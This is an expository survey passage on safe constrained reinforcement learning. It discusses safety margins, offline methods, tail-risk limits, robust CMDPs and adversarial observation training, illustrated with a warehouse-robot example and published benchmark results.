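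If a randomly drawn model has a one in 1,000 chance of being close enough, it takes about 3,000 draws to be 95% confident of getting one that is, though Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. Their guarantee also assumes a known limit on how wrong the initial model can be, and a starting policy that is safe in every model within that limit.

They compared this approach with enforcing the limit only on the average model. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, their algorithm kept the limit throughout training, while the average-model version broke it on both. They also used several critics to train a small remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle. The car stayed within its limit during training, and its costs were higher when the algorithm used only the critics' average.

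### Learning from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded episodes, without new trials. It suits tasks where trial and error is dangerous, but it makes errors in the risk estimate harder to correct. Suppose the recordings come from warehouse robots that never drove faster than one metre per second. The critic, which estimates risk, has to extrapolate to two metres per second. If its estimate is too low, the policy will choose the higher speed because it brings more reward. In ordinary training, the robot would then crash, and the crash would raise the estimate. With fixed data, the error can go unnoticed until the robot is in use.

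A natural response is again to estimate risk pessimistically. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes a method that takes an upper confidence bound from several cost critics and compares it with the limit before deciding what to optimise. Fewer policies then count as safe. As with the unseen accident, the bound helps only if the critics disagree about unfamiliar actions.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for reward, one for low cost and sometimes several in between. At each step, their method, CAPS, looks at the actions these policies propose and keeps those that would stay within the cost limit if the low-cost policy took over afterwards. It then takes the one with the highest predicted reward. CAPS therefore needs a cost critic only for the low-cost policy, not for every candidate.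 One version trains this critic without evaluating it on actions that are missing from the data.

This version kept the limit on 34 of 38 benchmark tasks. The proof of safety assumes a perfect cost critic, so it doesn't explain the four failures or guarantee the successes. Chemingui and colleagues justify the design by saying that current methods for estimating an arbitrary policy's cost from recorded data are too unreliable to ensure safety. Yet they also report that CAPS policies stayed safe with such estimates but earned much less reward. Their results may be better evidence that unreliable estimates reduce reward than that they cause violations.

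Another approach chooses actions without critics, using a sequence model trained on the recordings to generate actions meant to produce a requested reward and cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that unfamiliar behaviour causes trouble here too. Its upper bound on the gap between the requested and actual results is proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the lowest probability, over starting states, that the recorded behaviour produces the requested combination of reward and cost. If α falls from 50% to 1%, the bound becomes about 25 times larger.

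Asking for high reward and low cost is therefore risky if the recordings contain few episodes with both. Bai and colleagues give such episodes more weight in training and add a penalty for predicted cost. They adjust its size using an estimate of the policy's current cost, so their method again depends on a cost estimate.

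## How much reward does a margin cost?

The simplest way to keep a margin is to train with a stricter limit than the one the policy must meet in use. Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot sets the training limit at 0.04 collisions per trip instead of 0.05. The robot then takes the fast route on 25% of trips instead of 37.5%, and its reward falls from 7.5 to 7.0. On the wet floor it causes exactly 0.05 collisions per trip, which meets the real limit.

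The robot gives up 0.5 of reward on every trip, even when the floor is dry. It can give up much less if the limit applies to a long-run average. With a wet floor on one day in ten, a robot that takes the fast route on 35.7% of trips averages 0.05 collisions over all days and loses only 0.07 of reward. It needs to give up the full 0.5 only if it must also meet the limit averaged over wet days alone.

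Some changes need a larger margin. If staff start walking along the slow route and raise its collision rate to 0.05, the robot stays within the limit only if it never takes the fast route. To prepare for this, the designer would have to train the robot with a limit of 0.02, and its reward would fall to 6.

### The price of each unit

In general, a margin costs at least its size times the multiplier. The best reward V(d) is concave in the limit d, so a policy π with a margin of at least m earns no more than V(d) − λ*m, where λ* is the multiplier at the real limit. Therefore

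reward lost = V(d) − J_r(π) ≥ λ*m

In the warehouse this gives a loss of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which is exact because V is a straight line there. Usually V bends, and the loss is larger than this calculation gives. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) prove that, for problems with any number of limits, the best reward is concave in the limits and the multipliers are its slopes. As a limit gets stricter, each further unit of margin therefore reduces the best reward by at least as much as the one before.

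The warehouse with a third route, which earns 8 and causes 0.04 collisions, shows the effect:

| Training limit | Best reward | Total loss | Cost of the last 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.33 | 0 | – |
| 0.04 | 8.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.03 | 7.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 6.00 | 2.33 | 1.00 |

The multiplier at the real limit is about 33, so the rule gives a reward loss of at least 1.0 for a margin of 0.03. The actual loss is 2.33. A designer who reads the multiplier off a training run therefore gets a lower bound on the reward loss from a large margin, and the actual loss may be much higher.

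Mixing policies gives an upper bound. Let ζ be the largest cost margin that any policy can have, and R the reward of the policy that has it. If the agent follows this policy with weight m/ζ and the optimal policy otherwise, its margin is m. So the best policy with that margin loses at most

(m/ζ) × (V(d) − R)

Both bounds describe the best policies. Among trained policies, the one with the lowest cost can also get the highest reward, as happened on Hopper in tests by Belouadah and colleagues.

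The designer can tighten the training limit only so far. No warehouse policy causes fewer than 0.02 collisions per trip, so ζ is 0.03 and a training limit of 0.01 is impossible. A Lagrangian algorithm with that limit would keep raising its penalty forever, while the robot took the slow route on every trip. The designer could easily work out why in the warehouse, but in a complicated simulator, a cost that stays above the limit could mean either that the limit is impossible or that the algorithm has failed to find a policy that meets it.

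### How large must the margin be?

A margin has to be at least as large as the errors it covers, and small errors add up over a long episode. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) analyse a policy that learns from recordings and tracks its remaining cost budget. If its cost predictions are off by σ per step on average, the predicted total for an episode of H steps can be off by σH, so the planned cost should be at least σH below the limit.

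With a limit of 25 and 1,000 steps, an average error of 0.01 per step requires a margin of 10. An error of 0.025 requires a margin of 25, which reduces the effective limit to zero. These margins are for the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction, whereas errors that are too high as often as too low mostly cancel.

The theorem by Su and colleagues is a little more optimistic than its assumptions allow. It takes a margin δ greater than σH and concludes that the expected cost is at least δ − σH below the limit. But the assumptions keep the planned cost only δ/2 below the limit, so with perfect predictions the actual cost could also be only δ/2 below it. The theorem also puts an upper bound on the chance that a single episode goes over the limit:

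exp(−(δ − σH)² / (2HC²))

where C is the highest possible cost of a step. With 1,000 steps, C = 1, perfect predictions and δ = 25, this comes to 73%, so the bound is of little use at the usual benchmark settings.

Their method, B2R, creates a margin by changing the training data. It discards recordings whose total cost exceeds the limit and relabels the others as if each had started with the full budget. With a limit of 25, a recording with a total cost of 10 becomes an example of a run that started with a budget of 25 and finished with 15 left. The policy then imitates cautious recordings as well as ones at the limit.

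On average over the Safety-Gymnasium tasks tested, B2R used 73% of the cost limit and earned a normalised reward of 0.42. CDT, which chooses actions to match a requested cost, went 6% over the limit and earned 0.54. BC-Safe, which imitates the safe recordings, used 75% of the limit but earned 0.34. Two methods can thus keep nearly the same margin and earn quite different rewards.

Sampling error also calls for a margin, even when the environment stays the same. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals. Under approximate compliance, the policy's reward must be within ε of the best and its cost may exceed the limit by ε. Under strict compliance, the reward must be equally good but the policy may not exceed the limit at all. For a problem with S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the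 number of samples that suffices is

approximate: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) compares these two results. Strict compliance needs 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as many samples, where ζ is how far the safest policy is below the limit. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 16 if ζ is 25 and 400 if ζ is 5. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for strict compliance, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

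The extra factor comes from the upper bound on the reward lost to a margin. If no step earns more than 1, the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so a margin of m reduces it by at most m/(ζ(1 − γ)). To lose no more than ε, the algorithm must keep m within ε(1 − γ)ζ, and its cost estimates must be at least that accurate. Replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the first formula gives the second.

For average reward per step, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the limit by εζ/32, which is about 0.0001 when ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.03. A robot with a collision rate of 0.05 would need about 5 million trips to measure that rate with a standard error that small. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds a similar gap between approximate and strict compliance when the agent learns only from its own episodes.

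Like the margins from pessimistic cost critics, these shrink as data accumulate, so they can't be relied on to cover a wet floor.

### Limits on bad episodes

A designer can also obtain a margin by limiting high-cost episodes instead of the average cost. The value at risk at level ε is the smallest total cost that at most a fraction ε of episodes exceed. If it is kept within d, the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds d is at most ε.

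How far the average must then be below d depends on how costs vary. Cantelli's inequality covers every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. For μ below d,

Pr(cost ≥ d) ≤ s² / (s² + (d − μ)²)

The right-hand side is at most ε if

d − μ ≥ s × √(1/ε − 1)

| Permitted share of bad episodes | Distance required by Cantelli | Distance for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 s | 1.28 s |
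| 5% | 4.36 s | 1.64 s |
| 2% | 7.00 s | 2.05 s |
| 1% | 9.95 s | 2.33 s |

If the standard deviation is 5 and at most 5% of episodes may reach the cost limit of 25, the mean cost could be 16.8 if costs were normally distributed, but only 3.2 under Cantelli's inequality. The stricter figure is sometimes necessary. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 25 in the other 5% has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5.45, so it reaches the limit in 5% of episodes even though its mean is 4.36 standard deviations below the limit.

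Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the inequality into a training method called Canary, which otherwise works much like CPO. Their main reason is that estimates of rare events are noisy. If 2% of episodes are allowed to be bad, a batch of 100 contains about two bad ones, so a count of bad episodes or an average of the worst 2% is very unreliable. Canary estimates the mean and variance, which draw on every episode with any cost. This helps as long as more than 2% of episodes have some cost, though it helps less as such episodes become rarer.

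They tested it on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each and at most 2% of episodes allowed to be bad. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid with icy tiles. CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, while CPO here limits the share of bad episodes directly. The table shows the share of bad episodes in the second half of training, with the reward in brackets.

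| Task | Canary | CVaR-CPO | CPO | PPO (ignores cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% (81) | 3.8% (123) | 3.0% (203) | 69.4% (1,321) |
| PointGoal | 1.1% (4.0) | 1.5% (6.4) | 6.0% (12.1) | 51.2% (69.0) |
| IcyLake | 1.6% (0.67) | 2.0% (0.93) | 4.1% (0.96) | 30.8% (1.0) |

Canary kept the average share of bad episodes below 2% on every task, but it gave up a lot of reward to do so. On EcoAnt, CPO earned two and a half times as much reward as Canary with 3.0% bad episodes, so a policy at exactly 2% could probably earn well over Canary's 81. On IcyLake, Canary earned 28% less than CVaR-CPO, but 87% of its runs stayed within the limit, compared with 53% for CVaR-CPO.

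Much of Canary's caution on EcoAnt and PointGoal was unnecessary. The typical mean was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 below it on PointGoal. Cantelli's inequality requires 7 to guarantee that no more than 2% of episodes are bad, yet bad episodes were rarer than that on both tasks. A normal distribution would have been a far worse guide. Tangri and Calliess point out that it would have predicted bad-episode rates of around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal.

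### When stricter limits cost almost all the reward

On some tasks, training methods lose most of their reward before they control the cost of bad episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes and compared it with the usual limit of 25. They tested standard algorithms and OQ-SAC, a method whose cost critics predict a range of possible costs. OQ-SAC penalises actions by the average of the highest quarter of those predictions.

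The results differed sharply between types of task. On HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed threshold, OQ-SAC had a safety cost of zero in its worst tenth and a reward of 2,868. On Ant, its worst tenth had an average cost of 0.9, and its reward was 2,656. SAC-Lag was also safe on Ant, with a worst-tenth cost of 6.1 and a reward of 2,909. OQ-SAC may therefore have given up about 9% of reward for extra margin, though its runs varied enough that the difference could be chance. In a comparison with one run per setting, ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with lower cost limits also produced safe policies on running tasks.

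No method was safe on any of the four main navigation tasks. On PointPush, OQ-SAC's average cost of 20 was within the limit, but its worst tenth averaged 204. Tetteh and Fleming also tried four ways of strengthening the constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal and PointButton. As the penalties grew, reward approached zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

They suggest that control is possible when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. All of OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah episodes were safe, with a median reward of 2,931, but only 7% of its PointButton episodes were safe. This explanation fits the eight tasks. However, all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, so another difference between the two types could be responsible.

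Safe navigation policies may still be possible despite these failures. Chemingui and colleagues trained for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Tetteh and Fleming, and SteinGate kept nearly all its late PointGoal episodes within the same limit while earning about half of CPO's reward.

The amount of reward given up for a margin also depends on the method. EVO, which fits a statistical model of extreme costs, kept 99.7% of CarGoal episodes within the limit, and those episodes earned an average reward of 3.23. SteinGate kept 99.8% within it and earned 12.65, almost four times as much. CPO's safe episodes earned 22.86 but were far rarer.

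### Bad luck is different from changed conditions

When training limits bad episodes, the size of the margin depends on how much costs vary during training. That variation may have little to do with how much a change in the environment would raise costs.

Suppose one policy has a mean cost of 14 and a standard deviation of 5, and another has a mean of 22.8 and a standard deviation of 1. If costs are roughly normal, both exceed a limit of 25 in about 1.4% of episodes, so a rule that lets up to 2% of episodes exceed the limit permits both. If a change in conditions then adds 10 to the cost of every episode, the first policy's mean rises to 24, which is still within the limit, although 42% of its episodes exceed it. The second policy's mean rises to 32.8, and practically all its episodes exceed the limit. The rule allowed the second policy a thin margin because its costs were predictable, which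 was true only under the training conditions.

A limit on the average cost of the worst episodes protects against one kind of change, a shift in how often different episodes occur. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes equals the highest expected cost possible when no episode becomes more than ten times as common as in training. If that average is at most 25, cluttered layouts can become ten times as common without raising the expected cost above 25.

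Altered physics is harder to cover this way, because small effects multiply over a long episode. If a change makes each step of a 1,000-step sequence 1% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 21,000 times as likely. A heavier robot in a deterministic simulator may also produce sequences that never occurred in training, which reweighting the training episodes can't account for.

### A limit of zero

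Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, tighten the training limit all the way to zero. They argue that when any violation would be catastrophic, none is acceptable, and a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a tuning parameter. No policy for the warehouse meets a limit of zero, but a simulated robot can often meet it by standing still.

Ordinary methods work poorly when the cost limit is zero. A Lagrangian penalty falls only when the cost is below the limit, and cost can't be negative, so the penalty can never fall. A penalty that is too small leaves the robot unsafe, but one that grows too large keeps it overcautious. The largest possible margin, ζ, is also zero, which makes the sample bound for strict compliance infinite. CPO struggles for a different reason, which is that it devotes each update entirely to reducing cost while the policy is over the limit.

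SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. The main tests used a share of 75%. A share of 100% gives CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with exact updates, any share strictly between 0 and 100% leads to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost.

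The SB-TRPO paper compares the method with ten others, all with a limit of zero. For four of the methods, the table shows the percentage of episodes without a violation and, in brackets, the average reward. The PointGoal and CarGoal tasks are harder versions with more hazards.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lag | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 99% (7.5) | 99% (0.96) | 81% (13) | 75% (9.6) |
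| PointGoal | 68% (2.4) | 86% (−1.5) | 79% (0.11) | 15% (7.2) |
| CarGoal | 66% (2.1) | 82% (−0.89) | 75% (0.29) | 15% (6.1) |
| Hopper | 100% (860) | 100% (880) | 60% (160) | 72% (1,400) |

With a limit of zero, policies still violated the constraint on the two goal tasks. On PointGoal, the average cost was 18 for SB-TRPO and 9.3 for CPO. If the real limit were 25, both would have a margin, but CPO's larger margin came with a negative reward. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards during use, because even safety-focused methods left violations on the harder tasks.

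They also trained the other methods with a limit of 15, up from 0. On the easier tasks, the policies used the extra budget and became much less safe, but gained little reward. On the harder tasks, the looser limit raised reward modestly and clearly reduced safety.

### When a limit costs too much

Ding and colleagues start from the opposite concern, that a limit may cost more reward than it is worth or may be impossible to meet. In their approach, which they call resilient, the algorithm chooses the limit together with the policy. The designer supplies a price h(x) for raising the limit by x, and the algorithm maximises

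V(d + x) − h(x)

The method raises the limit until the multiplier, which is the reward gained per unit increase in the limit, equals the slope of h, the penalty for raising it. In the two-route warehouse, if h is 2,500x², where x is the increase in the limit, its slope is 5,000x, which equals the multiplier of 50 at x = 0.01. The limit therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.06 collisions per trip, and the robot takes the fast route on half its trips and earns a reward of 8. On a wet floor, it would cause 0.08 collisions per trip, 60% over the original limit.

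Ding and colleagues tested the idea on small simulated problems, including versions of the patrol task that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used. They started with requirements that no policy could meet. In the larger version, a robot trained with an ordinary constrained algorithm neglected the area where it was supposed to spend as much time as possible. The resilient algorithm lowered the requirements, and the robot trained with it divided its time among all three areas.

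A designer can use the same reasoning to set a margin, tightening the limit until the next unit would sacrifice more reward than it is worth. In the three-route warehouse, a designer who values margin at 60 reward per expected collision would tighten the limit from 0.05 to 0.04, which loses about 33 reward per expected collision, and stop there because tightening further would lose 100.

Relaxing a limit makes more sense for a target such as patrol time than for a legal cap on injuries. It also brings back the difficulty Ray and colleagues saw with penalties, because the designer has to decide how much reward would justify an extra collision.

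## Can a policy be trained to keep the limit in many environments?

A tightened limit protects a policy only if the designer has guessed how far its cost will rise. The designer can instead bring the changed conditions into training. The simplest way is to train on a mixture of environments, for instance by drawing a dry or a wet floor at random before each trip. If the two are equally likely, the fast route causes 0.12 collisions on average, and

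expected collisions = 0.02 + 0.10p

The average collision rate reaches the limit of 0.05 per trip at p = 0.3, so the best policy for the mixture takes the fast route on 30% of trips and earns 7.2. It causes 0.044 collisions per trip on dry floors and 0.056 on wet ones, so it keeps the limit on average but exceeds it on wet floors.

A limit on the average cost across environments only loosely limits the cost in any one of them. Costs can't be negative, so with n equally likely environments, the cost in one can be as high as n times the limit. For example, a policy could average 0.05 collisions per trip across 50 simulated floors and still cause 2.5 per trip on one of them.

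Letting the robot see whether the floor is wet changes the result but doesn't make the policy safer. A fast trip gains 50 reward per additional collision on a dry floor and only 33 on a wet one, so the best policy for the mixture uses its whole spare collision budget on dry floors. It takes the fast route on 75% of dry trips and no wet ones, which earns 7.5 on average. It now breaks the limit on dry floors, with 0.08 collisions per trip.

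### Requiring the limit in every environment

A robust CMDP replaces the average with a separate requirement for each environment:

maximise the lowest J_r(π, P) over all P in U

subject to J_c(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U

P is the dynamics of one environment, and U, the uncertainty set, is the set of environments in which the policy must keep the limit. If U contains the dry and the wet floor, and the robot can't tell them apart, the limit on the wet floor determines the policy. This is the same policy that a training limit of 0.04 produces. It takes the fast route on 25% of trips and earns 7.0.

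The two approaches differ when a change affects some risks more than others. Suppose a third route earns 8 and causes 0.04 collisions on a dry floor, but crosses a ramp and causes 0.12 on a wet one. A policy trained on the dry floor with a tightened limit would use this route, because there it offers the most extra reward per extra collision. To keep collisions on the wet floor to 0.05 per trip, the designer would have to tighten the dry-floor limit to 0.026. The robot would then take the third route on 30% of trips and the slow route on the rest, earning 6.6. The robust policy also causes 0.05 collisions per trip on the wet floor, but it avoids the ramp, takes the fast route on 25% of trips and the slow route on the rest, and earns 7.0.

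Part of the performance lost to robustness comes from the robot not knowing whether the floor is wet. A robot that could detect moisture would take the fast route on 37.5% of dry trips and 25% of wet ones, and would lose nothing on dry days. Even without a moisture sensor, it might infer the floor's state from how quickly it brakes in the first few metres. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, note that policies with memory can do better in robust problems, but they study policies without memory for simplicity.

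### Choosing the uncertainty set

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes the uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. In practice, the set is either a short list of environments, such as a simulator with three pole lengths, or all the transition probabilities within a chosen distance of the estimated ones.

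The choice of distance determines which changes are covered. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new probabilities p from the estimated ones q, which is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all next states. It is infinite if p gives any probability to a next state that has zero probability under q. A KL neighbourhood therefore covers events that become more frequent, but not events whose estimated probability is zero. A contamination set also covers those events, because it allows the next state to be anything with some small probability.

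Including an unseen event in the set doesn't help if the agent has never learned what follows it. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives an example without a cost limit. An agent chooses between two actions, and the right choice in the worst case depends on a state that never occurs in training but could occur in use. Each of four methods had 20,000 interactions with the simulator. Two robust methods that learned by acting in the simulator never reached that state, and they made large errors when the permitted change was large. The method that could start the simulator from any state found the robust policy at every size of change tested.

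A larger set of environments protects against more changes but lowers the reward more. For example, if the designer adds the dry floor with staff on the slow route, the robot can never take the fast route, and its reward falls from 7.0 to 6. If the staff raised the slow route's collision rate to 0.06 instead of 0.05, no policy would keep the limit in all three environments.

Sets of environments can also be too large because of an assumption made to simplify computation. Without some structure in the set, even calculating a given policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard. Researchers usually assume rectangularity, which lets the worst case vary independently for each state and action, so that standard step-by-step methods can find it efficiently. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that this assumption can make policies overly conservative.

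Suppose the fast route runs through ten aisles, and each wet aisle adds 0.004 collisions. If at most two aisles are ever wet at once, according to records, the fast route causes at most 0.108 collisions, and the robot can take it on 34% of trips and earn a reward of 7.36. A rectangular set treats each aisle separately, so it must include the case where all ten are wet. The fast route then causes 0.14 collisions, and the reward falls to 7.0. One weaker form of rectangularity allows independent worst cases for each state but not for each action.

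### Why a penalty on cost may no longer work

The environment with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost. Suppose that on congested days the fast route yields a reward of only 7 and causes 0.06 collisions, because everything moves slowly. If the uncertainty set contains dry, wet and congested days, the robust problem evaluates a fast trip using the reward from a congested day and the collisions from a wet one. With 25% fast trips, the guaranteed reward is 6.25, although the robot earns 7.0 on wet days, which are the ones that limit how often it can take the fast route.

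This causes trouble for Lagrangian methods. In an ordinary CMDP, reward minus λ times cost is itself a reward, and any standard algorithm can maximise it. In a robust CMDP, the total reward and total cost can come from different environments, so no single environment gives an agent the combined reward.

The proof that the right penalty recovers the best reward also fails, because it relies on mixing policies. The earlier half-and-half mixture combines a policy that enters the aisle, but would drive slowly in the hall, with one that drives fast through the hall. In one environment, an ordinary policy can match this mixture by heading for the hall on half of all trips and always driving fast there. In another, blockages divert half of the mixture's aisle trips into the hall, where they go slowly, so only two-thirds of hall trips are fast. No single rule for the hall matches the mixture in both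 environments, unless the robot remembers which policy it is following.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that this is a real obstacle in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. They constructed a robust CMDP with two states and two actions in which the best penalised value differs from the best reward within the limit, whatever the penalty. If some policy stays within the limit by a margin in every environment, letting the agent choose its policy at random before each episode removes the difference, because this mixes the policies' costs and rewards in all environments at once. They also caution that a Lagrangian algorithm may still find the best policy when the two values differ.

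Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues also found that gradient-based training can get stuck at a poor policy even with the right penalty. Their example has two environments, and a policy that always takes action 2 is worse than one that always takes action 1. Switching some choices from action 2 to action 1 improves the objective in one environment but worsens the constraint in the other, and the two gradients cancel. With a small change to the example, every policy near the one that always takes action 2 is strictly worse, so training that reaches that policy stays there. The loss in the penalised objective is at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), which is 18.6 at γ = 0.99, when the largest possible total cost is 100.

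### Robust training on simulated robots

Mankowitz and colleagues showed that trained policies exceeded their limits when poles, torsos and thighs were altered, then proposed two robust objectives. Both require the policy to stay within the limit in every environment of the set. The first maximises the worst-case reward, while the second maximises reward only in the unaltered environment, which suits changes that affect safety more than performance.

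During training, their agents act only in the normal simulator. At each step, three altered simulators calculate where the same action would have led. The cost critic learns from the next state with the highest predicted cost, and the reward critic from the one with the lowest predicted reward. The multiplier rises while the worst-case cost estimate is over the limit. This is a rectangular worst case, because the pole may be long at one step and short at the next.

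They then tested the policies on nine alterations not used in training (ten for the four-legged robot). The table shows averages over six tasks and all the new alterations, with five training runs per task. D4PG and DMPO are two standard algorithms for continuous control. Reward can reach 1,000, and overshoot is again the cost above the limit.

| What training made robust | D4PG: reward | D4PG: overshoot | DMPO: reward | DMPO: overshoot |
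|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Worst-case cost estimates account for nearly all the improvement in safety, since making only the reward robust barely changed the overshoot. But the improvement is partial. The limits on the cart-pole and walker tasks are 0.115 and 0.1, so an overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit.

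The robust policies also earned more reward on average, but these averages come from altered environments, where the ordinary policies also performed their tasks worse. The averages don't show how much reward the robust policies lost in the unaltered environment, so they don't necessarily contradict the idea that making a policy safer reduces its reward.

On one task, a walker with altered thighs, the robust policies kept their costs well below the limit in both the normal environment and a new one. Mankowitz and colleagues take this as a sign that robust training can be too conservative. Yet the multiplier stayed above zero, so the algorithm kept penalising cost. They explain that the agent acts only in the normal environment and receives single steps from the others, not whole episodes. Its costs can therefore be well below the limit where it acts while its estimate of the worst-case cost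 is still high enough to keep the penalty in place.

They also tried a softer version with D4PG that averages the predicted reward over the environments instead of taking the lowest. It did almost as well overall, with a reward of 723 and an overshoot of 0.12, but fell behind when the alterations were large.

### Separate worst cases for reward and safety

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, criticise this approach because it evaluates policies in the worst case but improves them with ordinary updates. The worst environment depends on the policy. In the warehouse with wet floors and staff on the slow route, for example, the wet floor is worse for a robot that takes the fast route on more than 43% of trips, and the staff are worse for a robot that takes the fast route less often. An update that treats the worst environment as fixed may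 therefore fail to improve the worst case.

Their own method is Robust Constrained Policy Optimization. It shares the abbreviation RCPO with Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, an ordinary Lagrangian method from 2018 that trains for a single environment. Each update of the robust method has four steps:

1. Search the uncertainty set for the environment in which the current policy earns least.
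2. Improve the policy's reward in that environment, within a trust region.
3. Search the set again for the environment in which the current policy does worst on the constraint.
4. Move to the policy closest to the improved one that is predicted to satisfy the constraint there.

The last step also works if the current policy breaks the limit, whereas a direct extension of CPO might then find no permitted update.

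Sun and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on how far an update can break the constraint. The bound shrinks with the size δ of the trust region, which supports keeping updates small, but it is far too loose to guarantee safety at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99, four actions and δ = 0.001, it allows a violation of more than 100,000, although the discounted total can't exceed 100 when each step adds at most 1.

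The experiments used three small problems, each with five runs and a KL neighbourhood as the uncertainty set. The constraint was a minimum on a useful quantity instead of a maximum on a cost. The method was compared with PCPO, which enforces the constraint only for the training environment, and with robust value iteration, which maximises the worst-case reward and ignores the constraint.

On the gambler problem, where the minimum was 2.5, only Robust Constrained Policy Optimization satisfied the constraint. Its reward was close to that of robust value iteration, so the constraint reduced the reward only slightly there. It was also the only method to satisfy the minimum of 0.7 on Frozen-Lake, a grid with slippery ice. On the N-chain problem, all three methods met the minimum of 6, so that test gives no evidence about safety. In a larger task with a neural network and random noise in the environment,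 Robust Constrained Policy Optimization satisfied the constraint and earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO.

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Mankowitz and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary algorithm trained under a tightened limit. Their results show that ignoring other environments is unsafe, but not whether the more complicated training gives more safety than a tightened limit for the same loss of reward, as it does in the warehouse with a ramp.

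### A guarantee that failed

Later work tried to avoid the penalty. Ma and colleagues adapted CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost, to use the worst case in both kinds of update. In a grid world, their method stayed safe under changes that could take ordinary CRPO over the limit. They prove that it comes close to the best policy, but it converges at the best known rate only if the uncertainty set is small enough.

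Kitamura and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2024. Their algorithm sets a target for the objective and looks for a policy that meets both the target and the limits in every environment. Each update corrects only the largest shortfall, so it never adds conflicting gradients together. The algorithm tightens the target if the search succeeds and relaxes it if the search fails. In tests on small random problems with five constraints, it quickly found policies that kept the limits and did well on the objective, while Lagrangian versions sometimes found no policy that kept the limits.

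They also claimed the first guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP. According to an erratum, the proof contains an error and this main result is incorrect. The search for a policy that meets the target can also get stuck. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) give an example with three states and two environments. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost. Training that starts at that policy and takes small enough steps stays near it.

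The same paper proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set for the dynamics is rectangular. Rectangular problems are tractable without a cost limit, so adding the limit makes them hard. The tests from 2024 still count as evidence that the algorithm can work on small problems. But if robust training fails to find a safe policy, a designer can't conclude that none exists.

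### Training under attack

The same worst-case approach works for sensor errors. Liu and colleagues trained policies while an attacker altered the policies' observations. The policy must keep the limit under every permitted error, and training approximates this by using an attack that maximises either cost or reward. The permitted error starts small and grows during training, because a strong attack at the start would keep the agent from exploring.

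In theory, a policy that keeps the limit under the most harmful errors keeps it under all errors of the same size. The table compares ordinary policies with policies trained under the cost-maximising attack. The last column shows the attack-trained policies' cost under the reward-maximising attack, which was not part of their training.

| Task | Reward without errors, ordinary → trained | Change | Cost under cost-maximising attack, ordinary → trained | Cost under reward-maximising attack, trained |
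|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 506 | −10% | 184 → 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 263 | −24% | 79 → 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 615 | −12% | 66 → 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 270 | −40% | 39 → 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 310 | −56% | 24 → 0.9 | 11.2 |
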